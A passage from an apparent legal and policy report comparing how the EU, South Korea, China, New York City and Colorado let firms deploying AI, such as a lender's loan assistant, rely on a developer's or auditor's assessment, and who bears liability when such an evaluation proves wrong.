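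The Act doesn't define "similar". One way to interpret it is to check which of the six required parts of the assessment would change. The table does this for two cases: the lender opens the same assistant to Polish applicants, and the lender keeps its applicants but moves to a new model snapshot.

| Required content | Same assistant, Polish applicants added | Same applicants, new model snapshot |
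|---|---|---|
| The lender's process | Mostly the same | Same |
| Period and frequency of use | More conversations | Same |
| People likely to be affected | Different | Same |
| Specific risks of harm to them | Different | Unknown until someone tests |
| Human oversight | Needs reviewers who read Polish | Same on paper |
| Response if harm occurs, including complaints | Needs a complaints route in Polish | Same |

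The Polish launch is not similar in the respects that matter. The lender could reuse its description of the process, but would have to reassess the people affected, the risks and the oversight. It also has no Polish test results, and can't get them from an assessment written for French applicants.

The change of model is more dangerous because five of the six entries stay the same, so a lender that counted matching entries would call the cases similar. But much of the risk comes from the model, and changing it can also make a safeguard much less effective even if the lender's description of it stays the same, as happened with OpenAI's confirmation policy. The lender should call two cases similar only if the facts behind its risk estimate, including the model snapshot, are the same in both.

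Article 27 also requires a deployer to update the assessment, but only if it "considers" that one of the six elements has changed. If a developer redirects an alias to a different snapshot without telling the lender using it, the lender has no reason to think anything has changed. Recording the snapshot's identifier in the assessment would at least give the lender something to compare at each software release.

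"Similar" could be read more generously. A bank that uses one scoring system for car loans and personal loans in the same country would gain very little by writing the same assessment twice, and the paragraph is meant to spare it that work. The paragraph also doesn't limit deployers to their own earlier assessments, so several small lenders with the same product could perhaps share one. However, *Recital 96* links the assessment to reducing risks "in concrete use-cases", and lenders with different applicants have different use cases even if they use the same software.

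Assessments by the provider and the deployer may also serve different purposes. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, finds them very alike on paper, since both require a firm to identify risks to fundamental rights and document its response. But the article argues that they differ in nature. The Act sets uniform duties for providers so that products can circulate throughout the EU, while it sets only a minimum for deployers' assessments, which member states and their public bodies may exceed. If this is right, an authority in one country could refuse to rely on a provider's assessment that an authority in another would accept. Gill-Pedro focuses on public bodies, whose freedom to decline a product is easier to defend than a rule that burdens private lenders.

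In November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to use for the fundamental rights impact assessment, with an explanatory notice on how their duty relates to the provider's. The Commission invites comments on the draft until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The Omnibus already lets deployers refer to, or copy in, relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment. This saves a lender some writing, but the lender is still relying on its own analysis.

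### Checking whether the developer trained the model lawfully

Data protection law has a closer parallel to the lender's problem with the system card. Developers train models on huge text collections that include personal data, and a regulator may later find that a developer had no right to use that data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considered what such a finding means for other firms that use the model in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024.

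If a model is anonymous, meaning the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it is insignificant, unlawful training should not affect its later use. If the model does contain personal data and another firm deploys it, that firm should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it lawfully. The Board suggests considering where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The assessment should be more detailed when the deployment poses greater risks to the people concerned, so a firm that scores loan applicants should check more thoroughly than one that summarises its own press releases.

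Article 27 lets a deployer use a provider's assessment in place of its own when the cases are similar, while under the Opinion the deployer should make its own check, whose depth depends on the risk. The developer's assurances are only part of that check. Providers of high-risk systems that process personal data must declare that they comply with data protection law. In the Board's view, regulators may take this declaration into account, but it isn't conclusive.

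In principle, lenders could rely on someone else's assessment of whether a model was trained lawfully much more than on one of whether it lends fairly. Whether the training was lawful is a fact about the past and the same for every customer, so one competent investigation could serve every lender. The Act's documents are also more useful here than for safety, because Annex XII covers the type and provenance of the training data, and developers must publish a summary of the content they trained on. A lender can read both, search for decisions against the developer and record what it found.

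The lender can't do much more than that, because it can't inspect the training set, and a summary of the contents won't show whether the developer had a legal basis for using each source. The Opinion leaves open how far a customer should go when the developer's answers are vague. The Commission and the Board plan joint guidelines on how the Act fits with data protection law, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. If a regulator ruled against the developer, the lender would immediately have to reassess its own use of the model, and what it could recover from the developer would depend on contract and liability law.

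## Laws in Korea, China and New York City that let another party's assessment count

The EU's AI Act lets a deployer rely on an earlier impact assessment only in similar cases, and a developer's system card is probably not such an assessment. Three other jurisdictions go further. South Korea treats some of a firm's duties as met if the developer has met its own. In China, a public service built on a model already filed with the internet regulator needs only a local registration. New York City lets an employer use a bias audit that draws on other employers' data.

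Korea's rule is an example of deemed compliance, in which one party's duty counts as met because another party has taken a specified step. China's is better described as inherited approval, in which an authority examines a component once and products built on it skip most of the examination. Both differ from a duty to pass on information, such as the EU's requirement that developers document their models for the firms that build on them. A lender that receives this documentation has better evidence but the same legal duties as before. Under deemed compliance, the lender may have nothing left to do, even if it has never seen the evidence.

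### Korea's developer clause

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with an Enforcement Decree that fills in the details. (The law's English name varies; CSET's 2025 translation is titled *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.) The heaviest duties for ordinary businesses concern "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used for hiring and loan review. Under Article 34, a business that provides such AI must manage its risks, explain its results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, assign people to oversee it, and keep documents showing that it has taken these measures.

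The Act distinguishes developers, which develop and provide AI, from "use business operators", which provide products or services that use a developer's AI. Article 26(2) of the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats an operator's obligations as fulfilled when the developer fulfils its own. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* (2025), a law firm's summary of a slightly earlier draft, adds the condition that the operator must not substantially change the system's functions.

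The ministry decided in December 2025 to finalise the decree largely as drafted, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). The operators' duties are now in Article 27. The amendment due on 21 July 2026 mostly covered other matters. A notice by the law firm Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), describes a wider definition of people who have difficulty using AI and a new public procurement scheme.

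### Which duties the clause covers

The clause covers the Article 34 measures. It doesn't cover a firm's duties to tell users that a product runs on AI, to check in advance whether its product is high-impact, or to do an impact assessment. The impact assessment duty is weak, because firms only have to "endeavor" to do one and the ministry can't fine those that don't. A vendor's assessment has some value to public buyers, because state agencies must give priority to assessed products when buying, but it doesn't change the agency's own duties.

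Even within Article 34, the clause fits some duties much better than others. Park (2026), in *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act*, explains that the ministry's guideline divides the work into 23 items. Seventeen apply to both developers and use operators, four to developers only, and two to use operators only. Those two are writing and carrying out the plan for explaining the AI's results. A developer can hardly fulfill them for the lender by meeting its own obligations, because those obligations don't include them.

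A deployer can more easily rely on a developer's overview of the training data, which is the same for every customer, than on its human oversight. The decree requires an operator to publish the name and contact details of the person who supervises the AI. If the developer's supervisor is in California and the lender names nobody, an applicant in Seoul would be given a contact who has no power over the loan.

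The condition about substantial changes is also hard to apply to a rented model. A lender that resells a finished scoring tool under a new logo has changed nothing. One that fine-tunes the model has changed the weights, though arguably not the functions. A lender that connects the model to its fraud manual has changed neither the weights nor the functions, but the model's refusals may weaken, as they did in the retrieval experiments. Changes in function are the wrong test for safety, because a system can fail more often while keeping all its functions.

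Park finds no rule in the Act or the guidelines on who takes over the developer's role if the lender changes the model too much, whereas Article 25 of the EU's Act has one. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that "develop" can include modifying existing AI, so a lender that alters the model enough may become a developer itself.

### A developer with nothing to fulfil

Anyone who builds on a general-purpose model faces a further difficulty. The lender can count a developer's compliance as its own only if the developer had Article 34 duties and met them. Those duties apply to high-impact AI, and a general-purpose language model may not be high-impact until someone uses it to review loans. According to Park, the ministry's guidelines don't make clear whether general-purpose models are exempt.

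BSA (2025), a software trade group, asked Korea's ministry to clarify that the high-impact duties apply to AI systems and not to models. The request is reasonable, since a model developer can't design human oversight for a loan office it doesn't know about. But if the ministry grants it, the deemed-compliance clause won't help a lender that builds on the developer's model, because the developer will have no high-impact duties to fulfil. The clause would still help a firm that offers its customers a finished loan tool bought from a specialist vendor.

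It is also unclear which firms need the clause. The Act protects "users", meaning those who receive AI products or services, and the ministry's guideline includes businesses among them. Park gives the example of a hiring tool that one company develops, a second resells, and a third uses to screen job applicants. In the EU, the third company is a deployer with duties towards the applicants, but in Korea it is a user that the developer and reseller have to protect.

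A lender that buys a finished scoring tool and runs it on applicants would likewise be a user with no Article 34 duties, so it would not need to rely on another party's compliance. The guideline also leaves out firms that use AI internally for their own business or provide only the outcomes it generates. The assistant in the main example talks to applicants directly, which probably makes the lender a use operator for the chat. It is less clear whether the lender is also a use operator for a score that staff look up and then announce. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) gives the example of a firm that develops generative AI and uses it to provide loan screening, which it classes as both developer and use operator.

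The guideline doesn't bind courts, and Park thinks "use business operator" is better read as the deployer, as in the EU. If a court agreed, Korean banks and hospitals would have Article 34 duties, and the developer clause would become their main way to avoid those duties.

### Measures taken abroad

A foreign developer's measures can probably count if they are the ones Korean law requires. The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so a Californian company can be a developer under it, and descriptions of the clause don't limit it to work done in Korea. But the clause refers to the developer's obligations under the Korean Act, and a developer doesn't fulfill those just by following the EU's Code of Practice or a voluntary American framework. According to Baker Botts, the guidelines map Korean duties to the EU's AI Act and to the risk framework of the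 US standards institute NIST, so foreign paperwork may cover much of what Korean law requires.

The decree has a second deeming clause, for firms that have taken identical or similar measures under other laws. Park says it covers digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships, if they comply with the relevant sectoral laws. Park doesn't list lending, and the laws the ministry had in mind, such as the Digital Medical Products Act, are Korean.

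Before a lender in Korea assumes that a foreign developer has complied, it can check whether the developer has posted its plans. Operators must post the main points of their risk, explanation and user-protection plans, except for trade secrets, and keep the records for five years. If the lender finds no posted plans, it should not expect the clause to protect it. Large foreign AI firms must also appoint a representative in Korea, whose tasks include supporting the high-impact measures. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, gives the thresholds for this requirement as about $662 million in total revenue, $6.6 million in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea.

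### Loophole or clear roles?

Min (2025), in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, argues that the clause frees the vast majority of businesses that use AI without building it from significant responsibility. Min lists it among several features that make the Act ineffective, along with the delayed fines and their low cap of 30 million won (roughly $20,000). In Min's view, data protection law is the only Korean law that still has real force over AI. 김 (2026), *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* ("The rights of the affected"), an interview with a director of the Institute for Digital Rights, likewise treats the exemption of hospitals and companies that use AI as the Act's biggest problem.

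Fifteen civil society groups backed similar objections from the National Human Rights Commission in their *Korea CSO Joint Statement* of December 2025. The Commission had found that the operators' duties did not protect people such as loan applicants. It also wanted impact assessments repeated before any significant change of function, and asked the government to turn a duty to "make efforts to cooperate" into a duty to cooperate. The last request matters for reliance because a lender whose duties lapse when the developer has met its own should be able to find out whether the developer has met them.

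Technology companies have also objected to these rules. CCIA (2025), a trade group, wanted the decree to define "user" as only the person who finally receives the product, which would exclude firms that build AI into their own services from the protected group. It also asked that a deployer that substantially modifies a general-purpose system for a high-impact use be treated as the responsible developer. The industry and the critics disagree less than their language suggests, since both would give more responsibility to the firm that decides how to use the AI.

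Park gives practical reasons for that allocation. The guideline requires developers to monitor the system in real time and collect feedback during deployment, although they usually have no contact with the people affected and can't intervene. A developer that publishes its weights on Hugging Face doesn't know who the use operators are, yet it is supposed to train them under the guideline.

The critics are right about the result for loan applicants, but the definition of "user" contributes more to it than the deeming clause does. The deeming clause leaves the developer responsible and stops applying when the system changes. The definition removes the deploying firm from the Act altogether, even if the system changes. The government's own AI strategy committee has asked the ministry to change the protected group from users to affected persons and to revise the division of duties among developers,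 distributors and deployers.

Korea's rules have had little testing. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, until late January 2027 at the earliest, during which it investigates only exceptional cases such as loss of life or human rights violations.

### China's filing and registration

China's rules depend on an examination by the state. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers such a service to the public must complete a security assessment and a filing if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has interpreted this condition broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. A tool that only the lender's staff can use falls outside the Measures.

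The company first tests its own model and then submits the results and supporting material through the provincial office of the regulator. A technical standard from 2024 set out the tests, and a national standard with largely the same approach followed in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as theft of trade secrets, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers where accuracy is critical. Its main numerical tests are these:

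| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |

A model can therefore pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, or after answering 15 of the 300 questions that it should have refused. A pass shows little about how far a model exceeds these minimum standards. The tests would also miss unfair lending. Discrimination accounts for nine of the 31 risks, but the tests cover what the model writes, and a loan score can disadvantage one group without containing any discriminatory wording.

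A service that calls an already filed model through an API, without altering it, can skip this process. Its operator instead registers with the provincial office and must display the model's name and filing number. By the end of 2025 the regulator had counted 748 filed services and 435 registered applications, up from 302 and 105 a year earlier. Registrations roughly quadrupled while filings grew about two and a half times, as one would expect when more firms build on existing models. Filings still outnumber registrations, partly because a firm that modifies a model or hosts it itself must make its own full filing.

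That boundary is much easier to apply than Korea's "substantial change", because the lender knows whether it calls the filed service or runs its own copy. But the boundary is only loosely related to safety. A lender that runs an exact copy of a filed model on its own servers has to go through the examination, even if the copy behaves identically. A lender that connects the filed service to a library of documents can still use registration, although the connection may weaken the model's refusals. Registration exempts the operator from the examination, but the operator remains responsible for the content its service produces.

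Approvals are least reliable for new versions of a model. The 2024 standard requires a provider to repeat its security self-assessment after an important update, but the provider has some room to decide which updates are important. The regulator's published lists identify a service by its name, company and filing date, but not by model snapshot. When a developer moves a name to a new model, as DeepSeek did with deepseek-chat, an outsider can't tell from the list whether anyone in government reviewed the new model. An application registered on top of it therefore relies on an approval that may predate the model.

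A service built on a foreign model can't use registration unless that model has been filed, and the foreign developer's test results don't substitute for the filing. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China. A lender could download a foreign open-weight model and host it in China, but would have to make a full filing. Under the 2024 standard, providers building on another company's foundation model were to use one already filed.

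In practice, the lender would run its Chinese assistant on a Chinese model. Its two assistants would share a name and screen design, but the system card for the one used in Paris and Seoul would not be evidence about the one in Shanghai. The Chinese approval wouldn't help the lender elsewhere either.

### New York City's shared bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 concerns hiring, so it would apply to the lender only when the lender recruits staff in the city. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates or employees seeking promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias no more than a year before using it, publish a summary of the results, and give candidates ten business days' notice. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

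The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 36% of women, the ratio for women is 36/40, or 0.90. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and still comply, although anyone who sued for discrimination could use it as evidence.

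The audit normally uses records of the tool's use on real candidates, which may come from several employers. An employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data only if it also gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool before. If there are too few records for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data and explain why.

This is sensible for a new customer, which has no data yet and would otherwise have no audit or an artificial one. The permission is also temporary, because the audit expires after a year and by then the employer has data to contribute. No other rule discussed here makes reliance depend on contributing to a shared pool of data.

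But an employer can contribute data and still get a result that doesn't describe it. Suppose ten employers pool the records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the tool advances 400 of the men and 360 of the women, a ratio of 0.90. One employer supplied 100 men and 100 women, of whom the tool advanced 40 and 20. Its own ratio is 0.50, while the other nine together have a ratio of about 0.94. All ten may publish 0.90. Pooling hides this employer's low ratio, which is perhaps because it set a different cut-off or recruits for a different job. The employer may never learn of it unless the auditor also reports each firm separately.

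New York City's independence rule excludes a developer's own tests, because an auditor can't have helped to develop or distribute the tool or have a financial interest in its vendor. The vendor may commission an outside audit and offer it to all its customers, but each employer remains responsible for having a valid one. The rule doesn't restrict where the auditor is based. Foreign hiring data would rarely be useful, though, because the audit needs the racial and ethnic categories that American employers report to the federal government, and few firms elsewhere collect them.

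Few employers have visibly complied with New York City's audit law. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers in the city and found 18 with a published audit and 13 with the required notice. They couldn't conclude that the rest were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. A firm that keeps a recruiter in charge of the final choice can conclude that it has nothing to audit.

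The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 on how the city enforces the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which isn't surprising if candidates seldom learn that a tool scored them. Too few audits have been published to show whether employers that used someone else's audit treated candidates better or worse than employers that commissioned their own.

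| Rule | Whose assessment counts | For which duty | What change ends it | Is a foreign assessment accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, developer clause | The developer's own measures | Article 34 measures for high-impact AI | A substantial change to the system's functions | Probably, if the foreign developer meets the Korean duties; meeting foreign rules alone is not enough |
| Korea, other-laws clause | The firm's own measures under certain sectoral laws | All or part of the same measures | No longer complying with the sectoral law | Probably not; the laws concerned are Korean |
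| China, registration | The filed provider's tests, as examined by the regulator | Full filing of a public generative AI service | Modifying the model, hosting it oneself or switching to an unfiled one | No |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | An independent auditor's, including on other employers' data | Yearly bias audit of a hiring tool | The audit passes one year, or an employer already using the tool contributes no data | No bar on foreign auditors, but the data must fit US categories |

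## Who answers when the evaluation was wrong

Korea's deemed compliance settles what a lender owes the regulator. An applicant whom the assistant wrongly turned down has a separate claim, usually under discrimination law, and the lender will want to argue that it reasonably trusted the developer's test. Depending on the law, that argument can defeat the claim, help show the lender was careful, or make no difference.

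### What reliance can do for a defendant

US securities law can give company directors a full defence for relying on an outside auditor. Directors can be liable for false statements in the registration document for a public share sale. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, however, a director isn't liable for accounts that the auditor certified if the director didn't believe they were false and had no reasonable ground to. The director doesn't have to check the figures. The company has no such defence and the auditor is liable for its own certificate, so investors still have someone to sue. A similar rule for AI would be hard to justify unless the developer stayed liable for its evaluation.

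In negligence law, reliance is usually only evidence of due care. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but the court held the owner liable because a whole trade can be careless. A lender that trusted a system card could argue that all lenders do, but a court could reject that argument.

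Relying on a developer's evaluation makes no difference where liability depends on the outcome rather than on how careful the deployer was. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) comes close to a general rule of this kind for automated decisions. Under it, neither using an automated tool nor complying with the act gives a firm a defence to any duty under state or federal law. A good test report could still help a firm, such as a lender, where the underlying law requires fault.

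### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado had earlier come close to letting small firms rely on a developer's assessment instead of doing their own. Its 2024 AI act required deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and presumed that those that followed the act had done so unless someone proved otherwise. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the impact assessment if it used the system as the developer intended, didn't use its own data to train the system, and gave consumers any comparable assessment the developer had supplied. On one reading, the exemption applied even if the developer had supplied none.

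Colorado repealed that act before its duties took effect. The replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk, a law firm, it omits the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that it also has no exemption for small firms. A lender with 40 staff has therefore lost both its permission to rely on the developer's assessment and the duty that made this permission useful.

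The 2026 law requires developers to give deployers documents covering:

- intended uses and known harmful uses
- categories of training data
- known limitations and risks
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- the information a deployer needs to explain a rejection

Developers must also notify deployers, within a reasonable time, of updates likely to materially affect the tool's output, including changes to model parameters. If the law covers the developer, the developer would therefore notify a lender whose model alias moves to a new snapshot.

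The list of required disclosures doesn't include test results. The duty covers only *known* limitations, so a developer that never compared approval rates between ethnic groups has nothing to report. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) invites comments on whether developers should have to disclose their tests and results, or state that they did none. Requiring that statement would remove the advantage of not testing. The August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), contains neither requirement, although an accompanying statement from the Colorado Department of Law (2026) lists testing among the things developers must disclose. The draft does require a company that builds a decision tool on another developer's tool to pass that developer's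 documents on to its customers.

### How Colorado divides the blame

The new act creates no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the documentation duties, and until 2030 the office must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. A rejected applicant sues under existing discrimination law, and the new act requires the court to divide fault between the developer and deployer according to their relative responsibility.

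A developer is liable only if the lender used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for, and the tool materially influenced the decision. A company that only rents out a general-purpose model may not count as a developer. The definition includes makers of components meant for decision tools, but excludes those who don't actually know that someone has built their component into one.

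Usage policies will therefore matter a lot. In late 2025, OpenAI's policy prohibited automating high-stakes credit decisions without human review, and Anthropic's required a qualified person to review uses such as loan approvals. A lender whose assistant rejects applicants without human review would break such a policy, and the developer could argue that it owes nothing. If a loan officer reviews each case, the use is permitted, but a court would still have to decide whether the developer "contracted for" it.

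Thorough review can also remove the developer's share of liability. The department's October draft presumes that a score materially influenced a decision if the reviewer saw the score and the outcome was consistent with it. A deployer can rebut this by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial other information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it covers a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion on independent grounds. If the lender rebuts the presumption, the decision is its own staff's and the lender bears all the liability.

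The rules were still a draft at the public hearing on 26 October 2026, and the attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general's office plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt, but objects that this statement doesn't bind the office.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department joined the suit. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge shielded firms from penalties for violations up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's injunction request. According to the National Law Review, many of xAI's claims are moot now that the discrimination duties are gone. In October, however, Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) described the case as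 continuing and enforcement as suspended. It is unclear how far an order about the old act protects anyone under the new one.

### What the contract promises

Developers promise very little about test results in their standard terms. In 2025 Anthropic supplied its service "as is" under its commercial terms, and OpenAI promised only that its service would materially match its documentation. A customer might argue that a system card is documentation, but a score in the card describes the developer's own test, and it stays true even if the lender's assistant does far worse.

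Both companies generally limited their liability to what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Their indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, applied to intellectual property claims and not to discrimination. For a lender that spends $50,000 a year on the model, the limit would be $50,000, or 2% of the $2.5 million that the student lender Earnest paid in Massachusetts.

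A large bank could negotiate better terms, although Colorado restricts what it can ask for. A contract term is void if it shields a developer or deployer from damages for its own acts or omissions that violate the state's discrimination law, so neither the developer nor the lender can make the other pay its share. However, a developer that supplied the required documents can still enforce an indemnity if the lender used the tool in a way the developer never intended or contracted for. Both sides may also buy insurance.

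Colorado's rule limits how far deployers can rely on a developer's evaluation. Some deployers would pay a developer to cover all their liability if its bias test proved wrong, and a developer confident in the test might agree. Colorado forbids such an agreement from covering the deployer's own carelessness, presumably because a fully covered deployer would have little reason to check anything.

### Suing the vendor directly

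Applicants may also be able to sue a tool's maker as if it had made the decision itself. Workday sells software that many employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm rejected him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, allowed the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it part of the job of rejecting candidates. A year later she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants too.

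The latest dispute concerns which state's law applies. Workday argued that California's civil rights law didn't cover the claims, although the company is headquartered there. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, Lin called the argument "odd" because it seemed to expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that Lin refused to dismiss the claims in June 2026. The ruling didn't decide whether the software discriminated.

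The agency argument fits a vendor that ranks candidates for its customers, but it fits the loan assistant's upstream developer poorly, because the lender wrote the instructions and set the cut-off, and the developer's model only returned text. A software house that sold the lender a finished scoring tool would be much closer to Workday's position.

### Defective software in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, but free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. The lender is a manufacturer because the definition includes firms that develop a product for their own use. The upstream developer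 can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component.

The directive won't help the rejected applicant, though. It compensates for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. Under its recitals, discrimination and pure economic loss do not create liability by themselves. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

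The result changes if the wrong evaluation concerned self-harm. An applicant in debt who tells the assistant about suicidal thoughts, gets a harmful reply and suffers a medically confirmed psychological injury can claim the whole sum from either company. Neither company can limit its liability to the applicant by contract. The developer is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the lender's product. Fable 5.1 did much better in Anthropic's self-harm tests with claude.ai's instructions than without them, so a lender that left out comparable instructions would give the developer that defence.

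A clean test result is not a defence. Manufacturers can argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may exclude this defence. The defence depends on the general state of knowledge, so a developer can't rely on its own test having missed the problem. It also can't easily argue that the defect arose after release if its own software update introduced it, including when it redirects a model name to a worse snapshot.

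A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer too. This matters most to a firm that buys a finished assistant and fine-tunes it. The firm can escape liability by showing that the defect lies in a part its modification didn't affect. That defence suits a car with new brakes and a defective original engine, but fine-tuning can change weights throughout a network, so it is hard to see which part the firm could show was unaffected.

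The original developer may also remain liable. A manufacturer's control extends to changes by others that it authorises or consents to, and a company that sells fine-tuning as a service arguably consents to the resulting changes.

### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors look at whether a bank understood the models it uses, including those it bought. SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was the main American guidance for 15 years. Under it, banks were expected to obtain evidence from vendors about a product's design and intended use, and vendors were expected to supply test results and state the model's limitations. Banks still had to validate the product themselves.

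On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the principle that a bank, or an outside party, should validate vendor products. It describes sound practice as understanding a vendor model's design, development data and performance, monitoring its results, and justifying any customisation. It drops the expectation that vendors hand over test results, which had given banks a useful argument in negotiations.

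The new guidance is also much weaker. It mainly targets banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act on unsafe practices. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose their own controls for these systems. The agencies plan a separate request for information on AI, according to Leung (2026), in *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7*.

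The exclusion could apply to just part of the loan assistant. If the language model only reads documents and a conventional statistical model calculates the score, the guidance covers the statistical model but not the language model that supplies its inputs. Errors from misread payslips would then enter the statistical model, even if it had been carefully validated.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, is stricter about bought models. In its 2023 statement on model risk (SS1/23), it expects a bank to confirm that a vendor's model has been validated to the bank's own standards, check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and monitor the model using the bank's own outcomes. The statement applies only to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, so it excludes many smaller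 lenders. A developer's evaluation can help with validation, but monitoring requires outcome data that only the bank has.

### A bias test that missed one group

Suppose the upstream developer markets its model for lending and publishes a bias test that found no gap across 10,000 pairs of loan applications differing only in the applicant's name. The lender files the report and launches the assistant. A year later, it turns out that the assistant marks down people who write English as a second language. The test couldn't detect this because every application was in fluent English.

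In Colorado, 1,000 such people applied. The assistant approved 45% of them but would have approved 60% on finances alone, so it wrongly rejected 150. A court finds unlawful discrimination on national origin and awards each of them $2,000, or $300,000 in all. The lender's trust in the test is no defence, but it may affect how the court divides the fault, because a lender that followed the developer's instructions and monitored its results looks less responsible than one that did neither. If the court puts 40% of the fault on the developer, the developer owes $120,000 and the lender $180,000.

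If the developer had never marketed the model for credit and its terms had prohibited that use, the lender would owe the full $300,000. It would also struggle to recover anything under the contract, since the test report was accurate about the applications it covered.

In the EU, the same mistake gives the applicant a claim against the lender under equal-treatment law. Once an applicant shows facts that suggest ethnic discrimination, the lender must prove that there was none, or that a rule with unequal effects served a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The developer's report would be weak evidence, because it concerns different applications and a different system. The applicant would have no obvious claim against the developer, and the lender's claim against the developer would depend on their contract.

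| Law or rule | Who answers for the bias | What the developer's test does for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, use the developer marketed | Lender and developer, by share of fault | No defence, but may reduce the lender's share |
| Colorado, use the developer prohibited | Lender | No defence |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody, as discrimination alone is not covered damage | Nothing |
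| EU equal-treatment law | Lender | Weak evidence |
| US bank guidance | The bank, to its supervisor, if the scoring model is conventional | Helps the bank understand the model, but the bank still has to validate it |
| Standard API terms | Developer, to the lender only, up to the cap and only if it broke a promise | Little, because the report was accurate about what it tested |

All of this depends on somebody noticing the error. From January 2027, a Colorado lender that uses such a tool to reject an applicant must explain the tool's role within 30 days and, on request, name the tool, its version and its developer, as far as the developer has supplied those details. The applicant then knows whom to sue, but a notice about one rejection can't reveal a gap between 45% and 60%. Someone has to compare approval rates across groups, and only the lender holds all the applications.

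## What WTO rules say about accepting foreign assessments

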